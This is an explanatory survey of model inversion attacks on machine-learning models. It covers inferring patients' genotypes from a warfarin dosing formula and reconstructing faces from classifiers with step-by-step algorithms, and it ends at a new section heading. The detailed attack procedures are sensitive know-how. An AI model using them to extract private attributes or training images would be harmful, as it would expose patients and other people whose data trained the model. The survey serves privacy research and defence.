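# Model inversion: reconstructing and synthesising model inputs, and the risk to high-stakes decisions

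## What does it mean to invert a model?

A trained machine-learning model normally takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns an output, such as a name or a drug dose. Model inversion means working backwards to an input from the output, or from the numbers the model computes on the way to it. Sometimes the aim is to find out what somebody fed into the model or trained it on. In other cases, the aim is to find any input that produces a chosen output.

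Engineers have inverted neural networks since the 1980s, to study them and to control machines. Since 2014, security researchers have mostly treated inversion as a threat to privacy. Decision-support systems, such as a hospital's dosing calculator or a military planning tool, analyse data and advise the person who makes the decision. The model inside such a system may contain traces of confidential records, which inversion could expose, and someone who can work out which inputs produce which advice may be able to steer the advice.

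### A model as a function

A trained model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) treats the input as a list of numbers, or features. A face picture in its experiments had about 10,304 features, one per pixel. A model that outputs a quantity, such as a dose, is a regression, and one that picks from a fixed set of labels, such as people's names, is a classifier. Many classifiers first compute a confidence score for each label, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the label is, and then select the label with the highest score. Online services commonly return the scores along with the label.

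A model computes its output from its input using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Training uses a gradient, a list of slopes that show how much the model's error changes when each weight changes slightly. The training program repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error. Inversion uses the same arithmetic but keeps the weights fixed and nudges the input instead.

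How easily an outsider can invert a model depends on their access to it. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients exactly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs, including any confidence scores, and has to estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and comparing the scores. For a picture with 10,304 pixels, a single step takes more than ten thousand queries. With label-only access, the attacker sees just the final answer, which small changes to the input usually do not affect, so they cannot estimate the gradient this way. They have to probe for the places where the label changes instead. Kahla and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2022, and the security consultant Ivezic (2026), in *What Model Inversion Attacks Actually Recover*, estimates that it takes on the order of ten thousand queries per class.

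These terms are not quite standard. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data. That attacker would have no training records left to recover. Under NIST's definitions, someone who inverts a downloaded model without knowing its training data is a "gray-box" attacker. Work on inversion generally follows the narrower sense used by Fredrikson and colleagues, in which white-box access means being able to download the model.

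### Why one output fits many inputs

Even complete access does not make inversion exact, because different inputs can share an output. For example, a model might compute a score 2a + b from two answers, a and b, each a whole number from 0 to 3. A score of 7 fits both a = 2, b = 3 and a = 3, b = 1, and the formula alone cannot show which pair a person gave. Someone who also knows b can work out a. If b is 1, then a must be 3. Scores of 0, 1, 8 and 9 each fit only one pair, so they reveal both answers, while every score from 2 to 7 fits two pairs.

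Weaker outside knowledge also helps. If past records contain the pair (2,3) nine times as often as (3,1), guessing (2,3) from a score of 7 will be right about nine times in ten. Researchers use the term "prior" for this kind of knowledge about which inputs are plausible. A guess that relies on a prior can be accurate on average but wrong about an unusual person.

Most real inputs are not small whole numbers. If a and b can take fractional values, every point on the straight line from (2,3) to (3,1) scores 7, so there are infinitely many candidates instead of two. *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and Nishikawa, 1999) calls inverting a neural network an ill-posed problem because infinitely many inputs can generally produce a given output. No closed formula lists these inputs, and computing them all is slow or impossible when the input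 has many dimensions.

### The general objective

Most methods therefore look for one good candidate. In its general form, the search is for the input x that minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ · R(x)

Here y is the wanted output. The first term, L, measures the mismatch between y and the model's output for x. For a regression, L can be the squared difference; for a classifier, it falls as the model's confidence in the wanted label rises. The second term, R, encodes the prior by penalising implausible inputs, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the mismatch. If L and λR are negative log probabilities, the x that minimises their sum is the most probable input given the output.

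Without the penalty, the result depends on where the search begins. Suppose the toy model allows fractions and the target score is 7. At (0,0), the squared error is 49 and its slopes are −28 for a and −14 for b. One step at a rate of 0.1 leads to (2.8, 1.4), which scores exactly 7. A step at the same rate from (2,2) leads to (2.4, 2.2), which also scores 7. Both are correct inversions, but no respondent could have given either pair. Lu and colleagues call the results of such searches "random inversions" because they depend largely on the starting point, which is usually random.

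A penalty narrows the choice of inputs, but it can also favour inputs that don't produce the target output. Suppose low answers are more plausible and let R be a² + b², with a and b whole numbers again. At λ = 0.1 the best of the sixteen pairs is (3,1), which scores 7. At λ = 1 the pairs (2,1) and (2,2) tie for best, although they score only 5 and 6. Lu and colleagues objected to early versions of the objective for this reason, and reported a small network on which the search failed to converge in 10,000 steps even with a small λ. They preferred to require f(x) = y and only then minimise a stated preference. In the toy model, the matching pair nearest to (0,0) is (3,1), and the one with the smallest a is (2,3).

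Image researchers mostly kept the sum and improved the prior. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of ten attacks, describes one that penalises pictures whose statistics differ from those of natural images. In another, the attacker trains a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic picture G(z), and then searches over z instead of over pixels. This builds the prior into the search, because every candidate looks like a face, even if it is the wrong one.

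*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) offers some proof of how much reconstruction depends on the prior. It studies an attack that searches for an entire training set using mathematical conditions that training tends to impose on a network's weights, and examines what the weights alone determine when the prior term is removed. An attacker can replace one training example with two others, one on each side of it, and the conditions still hold as long as both activate the same units in the network and keep the same label. If a two-layer network meets the conditions exactly and its training data do not span the whole input space, infinitely many false training sets also satisfy the conditions, some of them arbitrarily far from the true one. In experiments on synthetic data and small photographs, the reconstructions were further from the real examples when the attacker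 knew the range of the data less precisely. The result concerns one family of attacks, and it leaves open how much an attacker with a good prior can recover.

Instead of running a new search for each output, an attacker can send many inputs to the model, record the confidence scores, and train a second network to map scores back to inputs. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) follows this approach and notes that the goal changes when the model returns only labels. A label carries too little information to identify an exact input, so the attacker aims for a representative one.

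### Reconstruction and input synthesis

Two different tasks share this objective, because it does not depend on whether x ever existed. Reconstruction aims to recover an input that did exist, such as a training photograph or the prompt a user typed. Input synthesis aims to make any input that produces a chosen output. If a respondent answered (2,3) and scored 7, then (3,1), which also scores 7, is a failed reconstruction but a successful synthesis. Running the model once is enough to check a synthesis, but checking a reconstruction requires the original input, which a real attacker does not have. Even researchers who have the original disagree about how to compare it with the reconstruction. Wen and colleagues found no consensus on how to define data reconstruction or which metrics to judge it by.

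Synthesis can also produce a meaningless pattern that the model labels as a face, if the search only has to raise a confidence score. An adversarial example is an input built to make a model give an answer that a careful human would call wrong. Researchers distinguish Type I examples, which no longer show what the model reports, from Type II examples, which differ from a normal input too slightly for people to notice.

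Reconstruction has several variants, which differ in what the attacker recovers. The narrowest target is a hidden attribute. The attacker already has most of a person's record and the model's output for that record, and uses them to infer the missing entry. When the entry can take only a few values, the attacker can try them all.

A more ambitious attacker starts with only a label and looks for a typical member of the class. Whether this harms anyone depends on the class, and a typical "cat", for example, exposes nobody. Ivezic points out that the result resembles a particular person when the class holds a few similar pictures of that person, and otherwise resembles an average. Finding a typical member is closer to synthesis than to reconstruction, since the result need not match any real input.

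Recovering an exact training record is harder, and demonstrations tend to assume a well-placed attacker. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) introduced a "reconstructor network", which takes the weights of a released model and outputs one of the model's training images. The network recovered close copies from standard image classifiers, but the attacker already knew every other image in the training set. This worst case is useful for testing a defence, but a real attacker is unlikely to know that much.

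The last target is a user's query, which need not have been in the training data. After someone submits a question or a scan to a trained model, the attacker reconstructs it from the response or from the model's internal values. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of systems that explain their own outputs, counts this as a form of data reconstruction and considers its impact higher because it exposes current users.

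### From network inversion to a privacy attack

*Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error* (Williams, 1986) starts from the observation that a network links an input, a set of weights and an output, and that any two of them can be used to find the third. Ordinary use computes the output from the input and weights, and training finds the weights from the input and output. Inversion finds the input from the output and weights, using the same backward flow of error as training. The first inversions had nothing to do with uncovering secrets.

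Williams tried this on a tiny network that turned spelling into sound. It covered seven words, among them "can", "was" and "won", and took three letters at a time as input. To run it backwards, from sound to spelling, he set every letter unit to the same low value, fixed the desired sound, and adjusted the letters over about 50 rounds. The inversion was ambiguous because one vowel sound could go with more than one letter. When he fed in the sounds of "was", the letters read "wos" after the vowel sound and changed to "was" only after the final consonant. Williams described the general problem as underdetermined. His two remedies, both still in use, were to satisfy several outputs at once or to take the solution nearest a given starting point.

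Lu and colleagues credit Williams with the first iterative algorithm for inverting a network, and note that Linden and Kindermann, whose paper appeared in 1989, found it independently. Rossen's *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* (1990) avoids the iterative search by directly calculating one inverse, the input with no component that has no effect on the output. In the toy model, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 leaves the score unchanged, so this rule selects (2.8, 1.4), the only solution for a score of 7 with no component in that direction. By the end of the 1990s, engineers had applied inversion to sonar planning and to robot arms, where the desired output is a hand position and the unknown input is the set of joint angles. In such work the designer owns the model and wants a usable input, so having many solutions is often convenient.

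The term "model inversion" took on its privacy meaning in 2014. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) used it for an attack that predicts a patient's genetic markers from some demographic facts about the patient and a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended the attack to face recognition, where there are too many possible images to try them all. They instead used gradient descent to maximise the model's confidence score. The arithmetic was nearly the same as in Williams's procedure three decades earlier, but the person inverting the model was now an outsider, and the input belonged to someone else.

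### Current definitions and neighbouring attacks

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST now reserve "model inversion" for attacks that recover class representatives, and state that such attacks cannot directly reconstruct a model's training data. They still discuss inversion under data reconstruction, and treat attribute inference, which is what "model inversion" meant in 2014, as a separate attack. Their glossary defines data reconstruction and attribute inference but not model inversion.

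*Input Extraction*, from the research organisation RAND, uses "model inversion" differently, as another name for attacks that infer what users submit to a model while it is in service, such as text queries, uploaded images, sensor data or biological results. It contrasts these with data extraction, which targets the training set. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, follows NIST in defining model inversion in terms of class representatives, and classifies the recovery of a user's prompt as "prompt stealing". *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats model inversion and data reconstruction as synonyms.

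Because of this disagreement, a hospital can misread a supplier's certificate. A supplier who certifies that a medical model resists model inversion may mean, in NIST's sense, that nobody can reconstruct a typical patient from it. A hospital that reads the certificate in RAND's sense will conclude that its doctors' queries are safe, even though nobody tested that. The broad meaning, working from a model's output or internal values back to an input, covers all of these cases, but anyone making a claim about risk has to specify what the attacker recovers and with what access.

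Membership inference is one of two neighbouring attacks that fall outside even the broad meaning of model inversion. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) trained a second model to distinguish the target model's predictions on its training data from its predictions on other data. The answer alone can be damaging, for instance when the training set consists of patients with a rare disease. Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. A perfect reconstruction of the training set would show whether any given record was in it, but using membership inference to reconstruct the set would require a pool of candidates that already contained its records.

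Model extraction, or model stealing, targets the model rather than the data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes it as a model-to-model attack and inversion as a model-to-data attack. Extraction harms the model's owner, while inversion exposes the people the data describes. The two attacks can be used in sequence. An attacker with only black-box access can query the target model, train a surrogate to imitate it, and use the surrogate to compute the gradients that the target does not disclose.

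## How did inverting a drug-dosing model reveal patients' genes?

The right dose of the blood thinner warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient exposed to strokes, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks or months of blood tests. In 2009, the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium published a formula that predicts a patient's stable dose from details such as age, height, weight, race and other medicines, and from variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The formula is a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results.

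Researchers often publish such formulas in journals but keep the patient records behind them confidential. Fredrikson and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could infer a patient's genes from a published formula. Their 2014 study used the consortium's own records, from 21 sites in nine countries. The consortium had released these records without names, so the researchers could treat them as a confidential data set and still check every guess. David Page, a co-author of the study, had also overseen the data analysis for the original formula, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

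### The algorithm

The attacker in the study has the formula and knows the patient's stable dose. They also know how common each attribute value is in the population and how large the formula's errors tend to be, since studies often publish both. They know either just the patient's age, race, height and weight, or every attribute except the two genes. The main target is the gene VKORC1. A person has two copies, each with the letter G or A at a certain position, so the possible genotypes are G/G, A/G and A/A.

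The algorithm lists every candidate record that matches the known facts and runs each one through the formula. It weights each candidate by how common its values are and how closely the formula's dose matches the real dose. It then adds up the weights for each genotype and picks the genotype with the largest total.

An invented patient in her sixties takes 5 mg of warfarin a day. The attacker does not know her genotype or whether she takes a second drug that interacts with it. For someone her age, an invented formula predicts a dose of 7 mg, minus 2 mg for each A in their genotype and 1 mg if they take the second drug. In the population, 50% of people are G/G, 40% are A/G and 10% are A/A, and 20% take the second drug. The real dose equals the predicted one in 40% of cases, is 1 mg higher in 20%, 1 mg lower in 20%, 2 mg higher in 10% and 2 mg lower in 10%.

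| Genotype | Second drug | Frequency | Predicted dose | Fit with 5 mg | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | no | 0.40 | 7 mg | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| G/G | yes | 0.10 | 6 mg | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| A/G | no | 0.32 | 5 mg | 0.4 | 0.128 |
| A/G | yes | 0.08 | 4 mg | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| A/A | no | 0.08 | 3 mg | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| A/A | yes | 0.02 | 2 mg | 0 | 0 |

The totals are 0.060 for G/G, 0.144 for A/G and 0.008 for A/A, so the algorithm picks A/G. Dividing 0.144 by the sum of the three totals gives A/G a probability of 68%. Without the formula and the dose, the best guess would have been G/G, at 50%.

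In symbols, the algorithm picks the genotype t with the largest value of

Σ π(y, f(x)) · p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_d)

The sum runs over the candidates x that have genotype t. y is the patient's real dose, f(x) is the predicted dose, π(y, f(x)) is the probability of the real dose given the prediction, and each p is the frequency of one attribute value. The known facts contribute the same factor to every candidate, so the table omits them. π corresponds to the mismatch term in the general objective, and the frequencies correspond to the prior.

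Multiplying the frequencies assumes that the attributes are independent. Fredrikson and colleagues chose this assumption because an attacker who knows only separate frequencies has no basis for assuming any particular correlation, and they showed that when it holds, no other method makes fewer errors on average. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call the assumption very strong, since real attributes are often correlated. If the invented patient belongs to an ethnic group in which 80% of people are G/G, 15% are A/G and 5% are A/A, using those frequencies with the same dose and formula makes G/G the most likely genotype, at 62%.

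### What the attack recovered

Fredrikson and colleagues fitted the dosing formula to data from 2,644 patients and set aside another 853 patients for validation. The attack identified the VKORC1 genotype with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. The researchers also trained a model directly on the patient records to predict the genotype. It was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack, and the attack was better at recognising rare genotypes.

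For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing. The dosing formula depends on this gene but did not provide enough information to recover it. About three quarters of the patients had the most common combination of variants, and even the directly trained model could not beat guessing that combination every time.

The attack was also about three points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training set than for those in the validation set. This small advantage persisted on average when the researchers divided the patients differently 100 times, so some of what the attacker learned came from the training patients' own records. But roughly 19 of the 22 points the attack gained over guessing remained for patients whose records were not used to build the formula.

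### The risk to patients from added noise

Fredrikson and colleagues then tested whether differential privacy could prevent the attack. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a computation. Training becomes partly random, and replacing one record with another can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. At ε = 20 it is nearly half a billion, so the guarantee is very weak.

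The researchers trained private versions of the formula using the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the error function that training minimises. At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only about five points better than guessing, and it no longer worked better on patients in the training data than on others. That difference returned at ε = 5, and near ε = 20 the attack worked almost as well as it did without noise. The researchers also tried releasing a noisy version of the data set, from which others could train a formula. This exposed more genotypes at the same ε, and the attack's accuracy reached nearly 63%. A hospital therefore cannot judge from ε alone how well it has protected its patients against inversion.

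To estimate what the noise would do to patients' health, the researchers simulated a clinical trial. They drew patients from the validation set and followed each for 90 simulated days under three methods of choosing the first doses: a standard 10 mg a day, the ordinary formula and a private formula. A physiological model, whose settings depended on the patient's genes, converted the doses into drug levels and then clotting times. At simulated clinic visits, the program adjusted the dose according to the clotting time, as a real clinic would. The researchers then estimated each patient's risk of stroke, bleeding and death from published data relating these outcomes to clotting times.

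At ε = 5 and below, the private formulas raised the risk of death to as much as 1.26 times that under standard dosing, and generally made strokes and bleeding more likely. The extra risk came from the first week's doses, because the formula influenced only those and all three groups followed the same protocol from day 8. Private regression reduced the risk of stroke and death only at ε = 20 and above, where it offered almost no protection for genotypes. A hospital that wanted to keep genotypes private would have done better to use a fixed dose, which reveals nothing about them, instead of a formula.

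No real patient took part in this trial, and a relative risk of 1.26 does not show how many extra deaths to expect. Randomised trials had not yet confirmed that using genes to set warfarin doses helps patients. Still, the study measured how the noise affects the people the model is supposed to help, which privacy research seldom does. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that where privacy and usefulness fundamentally conflict, restricting access to the model may be the best answer.

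### A better private formula that is easier to invert

A year later, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) showed in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* that the simulated harm to patients came largely from the functional mechanism rather than from differential privacy itself. They used the same records and simulation, but first trained the formula with a penalty on large coefficients and then added noise to the finished coefficients. The penalty limits how far any single record can shift the result, so less noise was needed. Their formulas were nearly as accurate as the one without noise even at ε = 0.1, and the simulated risks of death, stroke and bleeding were much lower than with the functional mechanism.

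The more accurate formula was also easier to invert. At ε = 0.2, the attack identified VKORC1 for 45% of patients with one version of the new method and for 35% with the functional mechanism, which is close to the roughly 36% achieved by guessing. The mean squared error of the predicted doses was 1.82 with the new method and 22.57 with the functional mechanism, so the functional mechanism had protected the genotypes by making the formula nearly useless. Training on more data also made the formula both more accurate and easier to invert. When Wu and colleagues used 90% of the available records instead of 10%, at ε = 0.5, the dose error fell from 5.05 to 2.9 and the attack's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%.

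Wu and colleagues argue that this pattern is general. They assume that an attacker can invert the best possible formula, and that inversion gets easier as a formula approaches the best one. If so, any private training method that produces better formulas also makes inversion more effective. The second assumption is plausible but unproven. Differential privacy constrains the training process, but inversion exploits the relationship that the finished formula describes. If people with a certain genotype need less warfarin, an accurate formula has to reflect this, however little it depends on any one patient.

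### Is it a leak?

Some privacy researchers do not regard such an inference as a violation. Frank McSherry, who helped introduce differential privacy in 2006, responded to inference attacks on machine learning in a 2016 blog post, "Statistical inference considered harmful". He distinguishes secrets that people can keep by withholding their data from facts that others can infer without it. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, written during a dispute over the US census, gives the example of Mr. S, a smoker. Because medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that Mr. S smokes can conclude that his risk is elevated, even if he never took part in a study.

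Most of the warfarin result fits this description. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) later measured an attack's "advantage" as how much more accurate it is for people in the training data than for others, which differential privacy does limit. By that measure, the leak in the warfarin study was about three points instead of 22. The connection between VKORC1 and dose was also already public. By early 2013, more than 50 papers had tried to predict warfarin doses from these genes, so an attacker without the consortium's formula might have used another.

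Graham Cormode, a computer scientist, had taken the opposite view in 2011. As Jayaraman and Evans summarise it, a model creates a privacy risk if it allows more accurate inferences about an individual, whether or not that person's record was in the training data. This test depends on the baseline used for comparison. Always guessing the most common value is a weak baseline, because an attacker who knows someone's age, race and medical history can often do better without any model.

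Jayaraman and Evans compared attacks with imputation, a standard statistical method that fills in a missing value from the other values in a record. They trained neural networks on hospital and census data, then tried to infer the ethnicity of patients in the hospital data and the race or gender of people in the census data. In three of four initial tests, always guessing the most common value did at least as well as three black-box attribute inference attacks. An attack that combined the model's outputs with imputation was more accurate, but imputation alone did about as well.

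White-box access changed the result when the attacker knew little about the population. In the hospital experiment, the attacker looked for Hispanic patients, who made up 28% of the records. The white-box attack found the ten network units whose activity correlated most with Hispanic ethnicity and combined their signals with imputation. The table shows the share of each method's 100 most confident predictions that were correct.

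| Records the attacker already has | Imputation alone | With black-box access | With white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

White-box access to the model doubled the attacker's success when they had 50 records of their own, but they gained almost nothing from the model when they had 5,000. The network had learned how ethnicity relates to the other facts in the hospital records, and the attacker could use this in place of data they lacked.

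This knowledge did not depend on any particular patient. On average, the white-box attack exposed about 39 Hispanic patients in the training data whom imputation would have missed. When Jayaraman and Evans removed these patients' records and retrained the network, about 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 others became exposed. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 did not noticeably reduce the attack's success either, although it cut the network's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%. Together with the warfarin results of Wu and colleagues, these findings largely establish that differential privacy for individual records can hide whether someone took part, but does not reliably prevent others from inferring that person's attributes from a useful model.

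Jayaraman and Evans also conclude that earlier attacks, including the one on the warfarin formula, learned only what an attacker could have learned without the model. However, they did not repeat the warfarin experiment. Unlike in their black-box tests, the attacker in the warfarin scenario could read the formula's coefficients in a journal, which amounts to white-box access, and the patient records were confidential. Jayaraman and Evans's own experiments found that a model does help an attacker under these conditions. How much the formula adds would depend on what else the attacker had read about warfarin and genes, which neither study measured.

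If an insurer correctly guesses a patient's genotype, it matters little to the patient whose records made the guess possible, but it matters for prevention. Patients can protect themselves against a leak from their own records by refusing to take part, but refusing does not protect them against inferences from other people's records. Jayaraman and Evans see only two remedies for such inferences, which are limiting access to the model and limiting what it discloses. With a dosing formula, limiting disclosure soon conflicts with treatment, because doctors need the same link between gene and dose that the attacker exploits.

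## How are training images reconstructed from a classifier?

The warfarin attack tried every possible genotype. To reconstruct a face from a face-recognition model, an attacker instead starts with an arbitrary picture and changes it step by step to raise the model's confidence score for the chosen person.

### Adjusting the pixels directly

For their 2015 attack, Fredrikson and colleagues trained three face-recognition networks on black-and-white photographs of 40 people, using seven photographs of each person and holding back three. The attacker has white-box access and knows the target's name. In the basic version, the algorithm starts with every pixel at zero, then repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the model's confidence in that name. It stops after 5,000 rounds, or sooner if 100 rounds bring no improvement.

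The simplest of the three networks has no hidden layers, so it has one weight for each pixel and person. A person's weights, viewed as an image, form a rough template of what distinguishes their face, and the gradient is a mixture of these templates. The attack on this network took six rounds and 1.4 seconds on average. It took about 3,100 rounds and 21 minutes on the network with one hidden layer, and about 4,700 rounds and 11 minutes on the network with two.

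To test whether people could recognise the reconstructions, the researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and had to pick the matching person or answer that the person was not there. For the simplest network, they were right 75% of the time overall, and identified the person in up to 87% of the line-ups that included them. Guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. The network with one hidden layer produced only faint outlines of faces, and the one with two produced blurred images, but workers still did at least twice as well as guessing.

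The blurriest images came from the most accurate network, which misidentified 3.3% of faces, compared with 7.5% for the simplest network. A deeper network responds to complicated combinations of pixels, so the search can reach a picture that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist elsewhere. Wen and colleagues note that the 2015 method always settles on the picture with the highest confidence score near its starting point. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, add that the search often stops at a point that isn't a meaningful image.

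Fredrikson and colleagues found a partial remedy for their deepest network by searching over the values in its first hidden layer, which form a compressed code for a face, instead of over the pixels. After each step they decoded the picture, removed noise, sharpened it and encoded it again. This made the faces clearer, and later attacks developed the idea much further.

### Searching with an image generator

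In 2020, *The Secret Revealer* introduced an attack whose prior is a generator trained on public photographs of other people. The generator is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which it trains against a second network, the discriminator, that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones.

The attacker leaves both the generator G and the target model unchanged, and searches for the list of numbers w, called the latent vector, that minimises

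−log P(y | G(w)) + λ · R(w)

P(y | G(w)) is the target model's confidence that the generated face belongs to person y. The first term is 4.6 when the confidence is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%. R is the prior term, which in the 2020 attack penalises pictures that the discriminator classifies as fake. The gradient runs from the confidence score back through the target model to the pixels, then through the generator to w. A single step in w can therefore change the shape of a jaw or the colour of the hair instead of many unrelated pixels.

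*The Secret Revealer* reported identification accuracy about 75% higher than earlier work when attacking a face-recognition model that was state of the art at the time. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of inversion attacks, describes many later attacks that build on the same approach.

### The Plug & Play attack, step by step

Several of these attacks required a new generator for each target model. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) instead used StyleGAN2, a freely downloadable generator already trained on portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The attacker needs white-box access to the target model but no photographs of the people it recognises.

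The attack first chooses its starting points. It generates faces from 2,000 random latent vectors, crops the faces, and runs each one and its mirror image through the target model. It keeps the 200 vectors with the highest average confidence for the chosen person.

The second stage adjusts these 200 vectors. In each round, the program generates the pictures, crops them to resemble the target model's usual inputs, cuts out a random part of each, and resizes it. The random cropping makes it harder to raise the score with a pattern that works only in one exact position.

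Struppek and colleagues also replaced the usual loss, −log P. Its slope with respect to the model's raw score for the person is P − 1, which is −0.99 when the confidence is 0.01 but only −0.01 when it is 0.99. A face with the wrong features can reach a high confidence early and then hardly change. The replacement is the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

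In this formula, u is the list of the model's raw scores, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v is the desired list, with 0.9999 for the chosen person and 0 for everyone else. Because 1 − ‖v‖² is only about 0.0002, even small differences between u and v produce a large distance, and the gradient stays strong when the model's confidence is high.

By the end of this stage, nearly all the pictures score close to 100%, including some that look nothing like the person. The last stage therefore cuts 100 random patches from each picture, distorts them more strongly than during the search, and averages the model's confidence over them. It keeps the 50 pictures with the highest averages. Some misleading pictures that scored close to 100% when whole scored close to 0% in this test.

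To see how much each part contributed, Struppek and colleagues changed one part at a time and repeated the attack on a model trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of actors and actresses. The table gives the attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a second classifier assigns to the intended person.

| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 94.0% |
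| No random cropping | 92.5% |
| No selection of starting points | 90.3% |
| No selection of final pictures | 80.5% |
| Discriminator penalty added | 79.4% |
| Usual loss instead of Poincaré distance | 76.0% |

The discriminator penalty, which the 2020 attack used as its prior term, made the results worse. Struppek and colleagues had left it out because it pulls the pictures towards the style of the generator's training photographs and away from the target's. Their attack uses only the generator as its prior.

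The attack produced 200 pictures in about five minutes on one graphics card. Researchers still use it to test new models. For example, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) pairs it with IF-GMI, a 2024 attack that also adjusts values inside the generator.

### How attack accuracy is computed

Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructed pictures that a second classifier assigns to the intended person. Researchers train this classifier on the same private photographs as the target model, usually with a different architecture. If an attack produces 50 pictures for each of 100 people and the second classifier assigns 4,700 of the 5,000 to the right person, the attack accuracy is 94%. A real attacker cannot calculate this figure because training the second classifier requires the private photographs.

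The result depends heavily on the prior. When Struppek and colleagues replaced the Flickr generator with one trained on faces from works of art, their attack's accuracy fell from 94% to 75% on the FaceScrub model, and from 83% to 37% on a model trained on CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs. They also ran the 2020 attack against a smaller FaceScrub model, with a generator trained on the Flickr portraits. That attack reached 13%, compared with 88% for their own. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same target model, the same generator and the same method of selecting final pictures.

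The second classifier can also share the target model's mistakes, in which case attack accuracy includes false positives. As a further check, Struppek and colleagues used a separate face-recognition network to measure how far each reconstruction was from the nearest training photograph of the same person. The average distance was 0.72 for the FaceScrub model, close to the baseline of 0.63 for the real photographs.

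A genuine success on these measures does not mean that the attacker has recovered a photograph. Struppek and colleagues tried to reconstruct a person's characteristic features, and compared the attacker to a sketch artist. Their pictures were 1,024 pixels wide, much larger than the training photographs, and the generator invented backgrounds that the tightly cropped originals did not contain. It can also invent parts of the face, because a classifier only needs to learn what separates one person from the others. If only one man in the training set has a beard, the model may learn little else about him. A recognisable portrait can harm the person it shows as much as a copy of a photograph, but it does not prove that the model stored a photograph.

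### Attacks that see only labels

An attacker with label-only access cannot see a confidence score, so cannot search for images that raise it. The attack by Kahla and colleagues also searches over a generator's latent vectors. It generates random faces until the target model labels one as the chosen person, then moves away from the edge of that class instead of following a gradient, on the assumption that images far from the edge are more typical.

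The program then picks random points on a small sphere around that face's latent vector, generates a face from each, and asks the model to label them all. Points that receive another label show where the edge is. The program estimates the direction to move as

(1/N) · Σ Φ(z + R·uₙ) · uₙ

where z is the current latent vector, R is the radius of the sphere and uₙ is the direction of the nth of N points. Φ is 0 if the face at that point gets the chosen label and −1 otherwise. Suppose there are four points, to the north, east, south and west, and only the eastern one gets a different name. The sum then points west, and the program takes a step that way. If the new face no longer gets the chosen label, it cancels the step and tries other points.

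When every point on the sphere gets the chosen label, the program enlarges the sphere and continues. It stops when it cannot find a larger sphere that fits inside the class, and returns the centre of the largest one it found. Kahla and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the estimated direction approaches the true gradient as the radius grows. With deep networks, the estimate gets worse again if the sphere is too large.

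In experiments, the method beat an existing confidence-score attack and roughly matched the best white-box attack of the time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cautions that such comparisons used low-resolution images and older white-box attacks, and that newer high-resolution white-box attacks will probably do better than label-only ones.

The attacker can also use the target's labels to train another model. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes an attack called LOKT, which trains surrogate models on the labels and then runs a white-box inversion on the surrogates. Another attack uses the labels to train a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps to form a picture. The attacker can then use this generator to produce faces that match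 a particular label.

### Diffusion models and stored face codes

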